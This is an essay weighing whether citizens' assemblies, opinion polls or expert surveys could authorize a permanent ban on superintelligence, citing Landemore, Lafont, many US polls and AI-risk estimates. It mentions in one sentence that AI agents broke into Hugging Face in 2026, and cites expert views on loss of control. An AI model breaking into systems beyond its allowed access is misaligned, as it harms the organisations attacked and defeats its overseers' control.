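Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks bodies chosen by lot can exercise real authority. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power, whereas elections favour people who are rich, confident or well connected. She also expects a random group to solve problems better than a parliament of similar people, because its members bring more varied experience. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the research institute DemocracyNext, says on the podcast Denizen that members cannot seek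 re-election, so they have no campaign donors to please.

Assembly members are not elected, but Landemore holds that a majority can authorize the lottery that selects them, for example by adopting a constitution that gives an assembly certain powers. Juries get their authority in much the same way. In her latest book, *Politics Without Politicians*, she goes further and calls electoral democracy "beyond repair". *Can We Save Democracy?*, a critical review in The Nation, says she would rescue the democratic idea by "wringing the democracy out of it".

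Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, gives the main objection in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), which is that if an assembly's decisions were binding, all other citizens would have to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. The members will also have heard evidence that other citizens haven't, and the more it changes their minds, the less their conclusion resembles what the public thinks. This weakens a reply that Landemore's side might make, that the members are ordinary people and so will decide as other citizens would.

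Suppose an assembly starts out 55 to 45 in favour of a ban and ends up 60 to 40 against it. A supporter of the ban who wasn't there knows that some members who agreed with her changed their minds, but not whether she would have done the same. If the members publish their reasons, she can judge them for herself, but then she is no longer deferring blindly, and it is hard to see why she shouldn't have a vote.

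Landemore could fairly reply that citizens already defer to parliaments, since hardly anyone reads the bills. But voters can punish a parliament at the next election, and they can't do that to an assembly that has dissolved. This matters most if the assembly has imposed a permanent ban. A British petition, listed on Parallel Parliament as *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, would have bound the government in advance to enact everything an assembly on AI proposed. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures.

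Lafont would keep assemblies but have them inform public debate before the wider public decides. On a new question, an assembly can show people which considerations persuade fellow citizens who have studied it. If its members disagree with most of the public, campaigners can use the members' reasons to challenge the majority. An assembly can also embarrass politicians who ignore what the public has long wanted.

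British Columbia tried something close to this when 160 citizens, chosen largely by lot, proposed an electoral system that won 57.7% of the vote in a 2005 referendum. Surveys found that voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Some of these voters were probably deferring to people they saw as like themselves, but they chose to do so and could have voted No. Support for the same system fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009. Ireland's assembly on abortion likewise made recommendations that voters could accept or reject.

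### A vote afterwards

On AI, Landemore's own proposals are closer to Lafont's than their theories would suggest. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, the AI revolution, had already argued for a role for people chosen by lot. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from August 2026, proposes three stages:

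1. AI companies consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots and produce a draft statement within months.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, and a global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

She says the result would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. That could be useful, but it would not authorize anybody to close a laboratory. A binding ban would still require legislation or a treaty.

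A company can give an assembly authority over itself without waiting for governments. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed that an assembly drawn from the whole world replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. Such an assembly could tell OpenAI not to build superintelligence, but its decision would not bind Google or a laboratory in China.

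Assemblies might also help companies and governments trust each other. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Every hunter prefers to catch the stag together, but anyone who doubts the others will settle for a hare. Companies and governments might likewise all prefer to slow down if they could trust each other to do it. Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe, and they suggest a worldwide assembly independent of companies and governments. Its randomly chosen members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, so they would have to rely on technical evaluators. Even if the assembly made a joint slowdown believable, that would not amount to authorizing a permanent ban.

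### Assemblies on other technologies and other global problems

South Korea came closest to letting randomly selected citizens halt a dangerous technology. In his 2017 presidential campaign, Moon Jae-in promised to stop construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6. After taking office, he suspended the work and agreed to follow whatever a citizens' panel concluded. In the first survey, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to cancel them and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study and a final weekend together, the 471 remaining members favoured finishing them by 59.5% to 40.5%. With that many members, such a margin is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The government finished the reactors.

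A majority of the panel also wanted the country to use less nuclear power. Like the Swiss voters of 1990, the panel's members could tell related questions apart. Their conclusion took effect because an elected president had agreed to it and remained accountable for the result.

No worldwide assembly has had that kind of backing. The Global Assembly of 2021 considered how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Its organizers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups recruited a few people near each. A second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world in gender, age, education and attitude to climate change. They deliberated online for 68 hours and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. The negotiators had not promised to follow it, and it had little visible effect on what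 they agreed to.

Some of the same people later set up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that it launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. The assembly was to begin with climate and turn to AI in early 2026, but the AI round does not seem to have taken place.

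In 2020 the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global assembly on genome editing in the journal *Science*. Scientists had said that changing the genes of future children should wait for "broad societal consensus", and Dryzek's group wanted to find out what people would think after studying the subject. They suggested at least 100 members from around the world, none with a professional or campaigning interest in it. About two dozen Australians took part in a national jury in 2021, but the global assembly appears never to have met. It would have been a useful precedent for superintelligence, since in both cases a laboratory in one country could affect later generations everywhere.

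Stanford's deliberative polls use larger samples than citizens' assemblies. James Fishkin, who invented the method, has a random sample answer a questionnaire, read balanced materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again in private. Participants do not have to agree on a text, and researchers can compare them with people who did not deliberate. Stanford ran such polls with Meta in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. According to Landemore, they covered topics such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies may keep data. Another deliberative poll considered AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work programmes and parole. These polls covered how people should use AI but not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

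A deliberative poll with 1,000 participants would be a good way to estimate what the public would think of a ban after studying it. It would be less useful for drafting one, because participants can't rewrite the options on a questionnaire.

### What deliberation changes

Participants usually learn a lot, and many change their minds. In South Korea, nearly all the undecided members formed an opinion. Chwalisz and colleagues cite research suggesting that deliberation can also make opinions less polarized. They add that members practise skills such as listening and weighing evidence, which matter even if nobody adopts the recommendations.

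A citizens' assembly informs only its members unless it gets a great deal of publicity. Deliberation also can't remove a real conflict of interest. The woman with two years to live might fully understand why a healthy member fears extinction and still want the research to continue. Her chance of a seat in a worldwide assembly of 100 would be about one in 58 million.

### Who frames the question and picks the experts

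The Swiss assembly shows that neutrality can be hard even for careful organizers. EPFL's AI centre convened it, and a professor from the centre gave the opening lecture. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average, and they recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one possible recipient. This doesn't prove that anybody steered them, since people may fear a technology less once they understand it. Members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality in the exit survey, but they couldn't easily have noticed if an argument was missing.

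In an assembly on superintelligence, the choice of speakers could decide the outcome. An organizer who wants a balanced panel has to settle whether one in ten, half, or nearly all of the experts should be people who think extinction is a serious possibility. South Korea let the two sides write their own parts of the briefing materials and argue their cases in person. The same approach would suit an assembly on a ban, particularly if members could also call witnesses neither side had suggested.

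AI companies should be able to testify before such an assembly but should have no role in running it. Some recent proposals would involve them more closely. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that 100 randomly selected Americans should choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values an AI model should follow. A company would have to adopt one of them to win certain federal contracts. This would give ordinary people a real decision, but experts in government and industry would compile the materials for their three months of training. Industry involvement may be tolerable when members are choosing between ways to build a chatbot, but it would be much less acceptable if they were deciding whether the companies may continue their main project.

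Landemore's chatbot consultation has the same problem on a larger scale. She accepts that its participants may be unrepresentative and that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. This is partly why she wants people to check and correct the draft later. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions are not yet able to govern this kind of deliberation.

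The assembly's recommendations will also depend on the question it is given. Members asked how their country should use AI will probably propose labels and training courses. A choice between a permanent ban and no ban would hide support for a conditional ban, as it would on a ballot. Members should therefore be able to add options and amend the definition of superintelligence. They could also draft the question for a later referendum, which might be the most useful thing an assembly could do. Voters would then have some assurance that neither campaigners nor companies had written the question.

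### Which decisions suit an assembly

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are good at judging what a society values and how much risk it should bear, and at reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialized knowledge. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly can limit their powers in advance.

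On this view, an assembly could say what chance of catastrophe people should accept in return for new medicines, and whether a ban should end once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. Specialists should decide whether a particular system counts as superintelligence, or whether 10²⁵ computing operations is the right threshold for a pause. The assembly could also decide beforehand how long a government may ban development without a vote, which would answer the emergency argument better than trusting ministers to limit themselves.

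A citizens' assembly cannot neatly separate values from facts. If it recommends a ban whenever the risk of extinction is above 5%, whoever estimates the risk will decide whether there is a ban. Weighting votes by stakes raises the same problem.

An assembly on superintelligence could also be global or local. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for a public voice in decisions about data and AI, published an options paper with five designs for global deliberation:

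| Design | Use for deciding on a ban |
|---|---|
| Citizens review AI summits and scientific reports | Limited, if governments keep a ban off the agenda |
| An independent global assembly on AI | Puts the question to one group that roughly resembles the world |
| Dialogues in many places around the world | Reveals how views differ, but gives no single verdict |
| An online process that uses software to collect and sort opinions | Reaches many people, but they may select themselves |
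| AI questions added to assemblies on other subjects | Cheap, but leaves little time for a hard question |

Only the independent assembly would give a clear answer from a rough cross-section of humanity. The case for local assemblies is that people know best how AI affects their own schools and workplaces, and that a town council can act on what they recommend. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, wants both community assemblies and global deliberation. In September 2026 it was still working out how to run the community assemblies. In its report, summarized in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign warns that AI governance will lack legitimacy unless the people affected help to shape it.

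Local knowledge matters less for a worldwide ban than for a hospital's diagnostic software, and no town can authorize a ban for another. But local assemblies could do more than a global one to inform voters, which is what Lafont wants assemblies for. Hardly anyone would meet a member of a worldwide assembly of 100. If 10,000 towns each held an assembly of 50, half a million people would take part, and many more would hear about the assemblies from a neighbour or colleague before they voted.

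## Whether majority support in opinion polls is enough

Opinion polls are the quickest way to find out what people think of a ban, and campaigners often cite them as if they settled the matter. In early September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely US voters about Sanders and Casar's bill. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Three months earlier, in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful AI. The standards were chosen by 66% and the ban by 21%. The results probably differ because the questions were different, rather than because many people changed their minds over the summer.

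### Ten American polls

Three other pollsters asked about superintelligence itself, without mentioning a bill. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a 2023 survey on whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers whether and when anyone should develop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked whether voters oppose companies building superintelligence.

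The other polls concerned a pause or speed. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), which describes a Politico poll, concern a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concern how fast companies should go. So does a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Boston 25 News published.

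| Pollster or sponsor | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | September 2023 | 1,118 voters | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", pending stronger rules? | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
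| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or not until proven safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
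| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause the development of more advanced AI, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to the pace of AI development? | Most want to slow down, very few to stop completely |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
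| Bryson Gillette | End of September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Which of four paces should US companies adopt? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Only the words in quotation marks are a pollster's own; the other questions are paraphrases.

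### Why the results differ

Data for Progress asked a single question about the bill's temporary pause and permanent ban. Suppose that of 100 voters, 35 want both, 33 want the pause and would accept a permanent ban to get it, and 32 do not support the bill. The pollster would report 68% support, though only 35 voters want a permanent ban. The poll could also understate support for the ban, because some opponents of the bill might like the ban but dislike the pause.

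When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban and no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. But voters preferred standards, the middle option, to no regulation by 78% to 8% and to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting a world without rules. It found the same pattern with local data centres. According to its online summary, 57% would ban a data centre if the alternative had no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would support the identically worded ban if the alternative came with safeguards.

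In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Taken literally, that is a conditional ban on something close to superintelligence, and it had four times the support of the ban that was less popular than standards. One reason for the difference is that the less popular ban covered everything more powerful than today's systems. Another is probably that respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement, without a rival policy to choose instead, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

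Some pollsters include arguments in their questions. The AI Policy Institute paired most of its options with the best objection to them, which makes answers more considered but also makes them depend on how well the objection is written. Verasight began its question with "Some experts have proposed" and mentioned no experts who opposed the proposal.

Poll questions about the speed of AI development are the easiest to misread as support for a ban. In May 2026, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the voters in a September survey said the same. People can hold this view without wanting a ban, just as people who think cars go too fast down their street usually want a speed limit. CBS News found that most Americans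 want the country to develop AI faster than China does, and that many expect medical and scientific breakthroughs from it, which helps explain why so few want to stop it altogether.

Even a simple question about the danger of AI can produce very different numbers, any of which a campaigner could accurately cite. In September 2026, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Politico's poll that month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But in October only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

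### How many people want a permanent ban

The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is proven safe and controllable. The institute's summary gives no separate figures for the two groups. For expert-level AI, which is less capable, 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted to halt development until it is proven safe and controllable.

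Anyone who would never allow expert-level AI would presumably never allow superhuman AI either, so the "never" group should be at least 17% of respondents. If the 64% split in the same proportion as the answers on expert-level AI, about 19% would say "never" and 45% "not until proven safe". That is only a guess, and the "never" share could well be higher because superhuman AI is more frightening. But it would have to be about three times the "never" share for expert-level AI to make up a majority of Americans.

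The AI Policy Institute's 2023 question is closer to a permanent ban. PC Gamer writes that 63% wanted regulation to stop superintelligence from "ever being achieved". Respondents could have wanted to prevent it without having decided whether to do so temporarily or permanently. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% opposed companies building superintelligence, but the question specified no time limit. People can also oppose something without wanting a law against it. Many disapprove of gambling, for example, but would leave it legal.

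There is fairly good evidence that most Americans do not want companies to build superintelligence under present conditions, but no good evidence that most would keep a ban after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. The polls are rather like the hypothetical referendum in which a permanent ban could win even though most voters preferred a conditional one.

A pollster could compare support for a permanent ban with support for a conditional one at little cost. Half of the sample would say whether they support a permanent ban, and the other half whether they support a ban that ends when stated conditions are met. Then everyone would say which of the two they prefer if there has to be a ban. Campaigners on either side could commission this survey, but apparently none has.

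### Sponsors and samples

Several of these sponsors have policy goals. The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence in the same month as its survey. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* says the institute exists to teach policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight, and that it has a sister organization for advocacy. The institute's survey found that voters preferred oversight to every other option offered.

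A campaign group's sponsorship of a poll is no reason to think anyone invented the numbers. Sponsors influence polls mostly by choosing the questions and deciding which results to put in the headline. The best check is to compare their results with polls by news organizations and universities that are not campaigning for a ban. Those polls also found large majorities for going more slowly, so the sponsors did not create that majority. But Politico found just under half in favour of a pause, and Quinnipiac found 30% in favour of stopping.

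The samples differ too. AP-NORC recruited its panel at random. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people join by choice, then weighted the answers by factors such as age, education and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for people who click through a survey to collect the reward. When the Pew Research Center tested a panel of this kind in 2022, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. To limit the problem, the AI Policy Institute gives less weight to respondents who fail attention checks. Neither careless respondents nor a margin of error of about four points could plausibly explain the difference between 68% support for a bill and 21% for a ban.

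### Opinions that people form on the spot

Only 7% of the Data for Progress sample did not take a side on a bill that Sanders and Casar had announced six days before the results came out. Most respondents can hardly have studied it. People will even give opinions on laws that don't exist. In 1978 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about repealing a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and about a third gave an opinion.

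The political scientist Philip Converse is the best-known sceptic about such answers. In a 1964 essay, he used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The interviewers asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. So many people switched sides between interviews, and with so little pattern, that Converse concluded most had no real opinion. He modelled the public as a small group with fixed views and a large group who answered at random.

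A majority in the polls can hold steady even if most of the people in it have no firm opinion. Suppose 25 of 100 people firmly want a ban, 15 firmly oppose one and the other 60 answer by tossing a coin. On average, 55 people will favour a ban, 30 of them by chance, and 45 will oppose it. If the same people are polled again, about 30 will change sides, but the result will still be about 55 to 45.

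Random guessing cannot explain a lopsided result, because it pushes the total towards an even split. In the Verasight survey, 16% opposed a pause. If the guessers had divided evenly, they could have made up at most 32% of the sample, and at least half of the sample would have been genuine supporters. (This assumption is slightly generous to the poll, since mentioning experts who want a pause probably tips some guessers towards it.) Support was also not very intense, with 36% strongly in favour and 31% somewhat in favour.

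John Zaller, another political scientist, gave a more charitable explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought that most people have several considerations that point in different directions, and answer a survey with whichever ones come to mind first. Someone who read this morning about AI agents breaking into a company's computers will probably support a ban, but the same person might hesitate after reading about a new cancer drug. In this view, people have real reasons for their answers but haven't yet weighed those reasons against each other. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) describes a survey that had 1,087 adults answer aloud in their own words, partly because multiple-choice questions hide this kind of ambivalence.

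Zaller's account seems to fit the AI polls better than Converse's. If people were merely guessing, so many probably wouldn't reject an unregulated industry in survey after survey, whatever the exact question. Ambivalence would explain why they want control over AI but also choose whichever option lets them keep some of the benefits. A legislature can use such opinions as a rough guide to what people care about, but they are a poor basis for a permanent decision, which should depend on how people weigh those concerns once they have thought about them.

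### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September several current and former employees of AI companies warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Most of the polls in the table date from the following weeks, so they might reflect temporary alarm.

The one useful poll series suggests that the incidents did not make Americans more worried about AI. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 it was 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September it was 53%. The increase came before the incidents, and responses to this question showed no further increase after them.

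The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second survey ended only days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the results mostly reflect opinion before the disclosure. General views of AI were stable between the two surveys, but opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points to 61%, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. This suggests that people can change their minds about a specific proposal while their general view of AI stays the same.

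Support for a ban may have jumped in the same way, but no pollster seems to have asked the same question about banning superintelligence before and after the summer. The "too fast" figures, 71% in May and 64% in September, cannot show whether it did, because they come from different pollsters with different methods. Supporters of a ban can at least say that public unease predates the latest scare and has lasted.

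### Outside the United States

Almost all the evidence so far concerns Americans, who are about one in 22 of the world's adults. Even if all of them wanted a permanent worldwide ban, we still wouldn't know what adults in other countries want.

In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans. American polls found similar support when the question had no condition attached. ControlAI campaigns for such a law, so the earlier caution about sponsors applies.

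Surveys that cover many countries ask about AI in general, and their results differ widely from country to country. In Ipsos data published in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

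The Chinese and the Koreans may still support a ban on superintelligence, since a person can like a translation app and not want anyone to build a machine that outperforms all humans. But the figures are a good reason not to assume that the rest of the world agrees with the United States.

No pollster appears to have asked a worldwide sample about a permanent ban, so for now a claim that humanity wants one is a guess. Such a poll would be feasible, since Gallup already surveys people in more than 140 countries in a typical year, usually about 1,000 in each. Pollsters would need to weight the results by population, because otherwise an Estonian's answer would count for about a thousand times as much as an Indian's. They would also have to explain superintelligence to people who have never used a computer, and many answers from dictatorships would be unreliable.

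### From a majority to a law

Supporters of a ban often argue that most people want one and that a democratic government may therefore enact it. The Future of Life Institute described its poll results as a "clear mandate" for policymakers and companies to proceed cautiously. In 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* argued similarly for slowing down, on the grounds that Washington's job is to protect voters rather than unelected executives.

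Congress has the power to pass an ordinary ban, and would have it even if only 30% of the public agreed, so its authority doesn't come from polls. Supporters who cite polls want to claim something more, that the people have already decided and legislators only have to carry out the decision, but even perfectly accurate polls can't establish this.

There is no agreed rule for which poll decides. The law fixes a referendum's question, date and required majority in advance, but a pollster can ask a dozen questions and anyone can then quote the answer they like. Supporters of Sanders's bill can cite a majority of 68% to 25%, and people who prefer safety standards can cite one of 66% to 21%. Each side could claim that the public has authorized its policy.

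There is also no agreement on who should act, so someone who favours a ban in a poll does not necessarily want this Congress to write it. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters wanted a careful approach to AI, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But when asked who should oversee it, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the AP-NORC survey, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party to handle AI.

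Polls also fall short on equal participation, though they have a serious defence. The political scientist Sidney Verba argued in the 1990s that a good survey represents citizens more equally than most politics does, because a random sample includes poor and busy people who never write to a senator and often don't vote. This advantage makes polls valuable evidence of what people think, but a vote is open to everyone entitled to take part. The woman with two years to live could go to a polling station, while a pollster will almost certainly never call her. Pollsters also improve their estimates by giving less weight to respondents who fail an attention check, whereas an election official who did the same to inattentive voters would be committing fraud.

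A citizens' assembly also leaves most people out, but a law or an elected government can give it authority in advance. A legislature could give a survey authority in the same way, for instance by promising to hold a vote if a public body using an approved question finds 60% support two years in a row. Nobody has done this for any of the polls in the table.

Finally, the respondents are not responsible for the outcome. They know their answers will have no effect, so they can support a ban without asking what they or anyone else would lose by it. This is partly true of voters in a referendum, since one vote rarely matters, but they know that together they are deciding. Unlike the 1,300 people who answered the survey, legislators have to put their names to a ban, face the people who lose by it, and risk being voted out if it turns out to be a terrible mistake.

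These gaps matter less for a two-year pause than for a ban that later majorities cannot easily repeal, because a government can soon find out whether people still agree with the pause.

### Majorities that governments ignore

Supporters of a ban have a good reply. If polls can't authorize a ban, they say, it is hard to see what authorizes the present situation, in which companies try to build superintelligence although most people don't want them to. This unease has also lasted much longer than one month:

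- In August 2023, 72% of US voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, as Vox reported.
- In 2025, 77% wanted companies to take their time and get AI right, even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.
- In September 2026, 77% told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

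The questions differ, so these figures do not form a trend, but they all favor the same side over three years and are too lopsided to be mostly guesswork. The share of Americans who think the government does too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Yet Mousicos notes that there were no federal laws on AI by the end of October 2026. Sanders complained at a forum in September that the public had had "virtually no input" into the technology, Common Dreams reported.

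Governments may often neglect majority opinion. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared responses to 1,779 survey questions with what the US government later did. After accounting for what rich people and organized interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on most issues, so the majority often gets its way regardless. On AI regulation, though, opposition from companies that can spend heavily on lobbying could plausibly help explain why so little has happened.

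Opinion polls rebut the claim that the public has accepted the race to build superintelligence by not stopping it. As Madison and Paine thought, silence can count as consent when people have a real chance to object, but people have objected to this race whenever pollsters have asked. They can object to it without wanting a permanent global ban, however, so their objections don't authorize one.

The majority has most consistently asked for slower development and binding safety rules. Congress could provide both without banning anything permanently, and support for a ban might well fall if it did, as support for banning data centres fell once safeguards were on offer. Even so, a majority this large and persistent is entitled, at the very least, to a public vote in Congress on the question, and members who vote to leave things as they are should have to explain why.

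## Whether expert consensus is enough

AI researchers know the technology better than the people who answer polls, so a government might cite their agreement as its authority for a ban, much as campaigners cite polls. This would work only if experts do agree on a ban and their agreement gives somebody the right to impose one.

### What experts agree on

The claim that experts oppose superintelligence could mean that they think it is feasible soon, that it could cause human extinction, that nobody can make it safe in time, or that governments should ban it permanently. None of these views follows from the others. For example, an expert who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone may think it is a century away.

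Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a large survey published in September 2026 by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They answered in December 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face and much else that has since alarmed people.

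These researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. The date was 2047 in the 2023 round and 2059 in the 2022 round. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions describe almost the same event, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view.

Other evidence on timing is just as mixed. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9% thought it already existed, while 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its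 own successor by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and its median member expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, according to Portfolio.

Experts agree more widely that the danger is real. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Most therefore take the danger seriously, although the typical respondent thinks the disaster will probably not happen.

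*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of AI risk ranging from under 0.01%, by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Estimates that rest on such different assumptions can't simply be averaged.

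Some experts reject predictions of AI catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can test them. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an AI system that tried to make a virus to kill everyone would probably fail. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes both. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) put it at 0.38%.

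In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Campaigners could easily misread this result, because a catastrophe could mean a financial loss of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The researchers also warn against adding the 18 probabilities together because the risks overlap, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

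Experts who doubt that anyone can make superintelligence safe in time usually claim only that nobody can guarantee it. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which about a hundred experts contribute. According to its January 2025 edition, some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted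 more safety research, which would make little sense if they thought the problem was hopeless.

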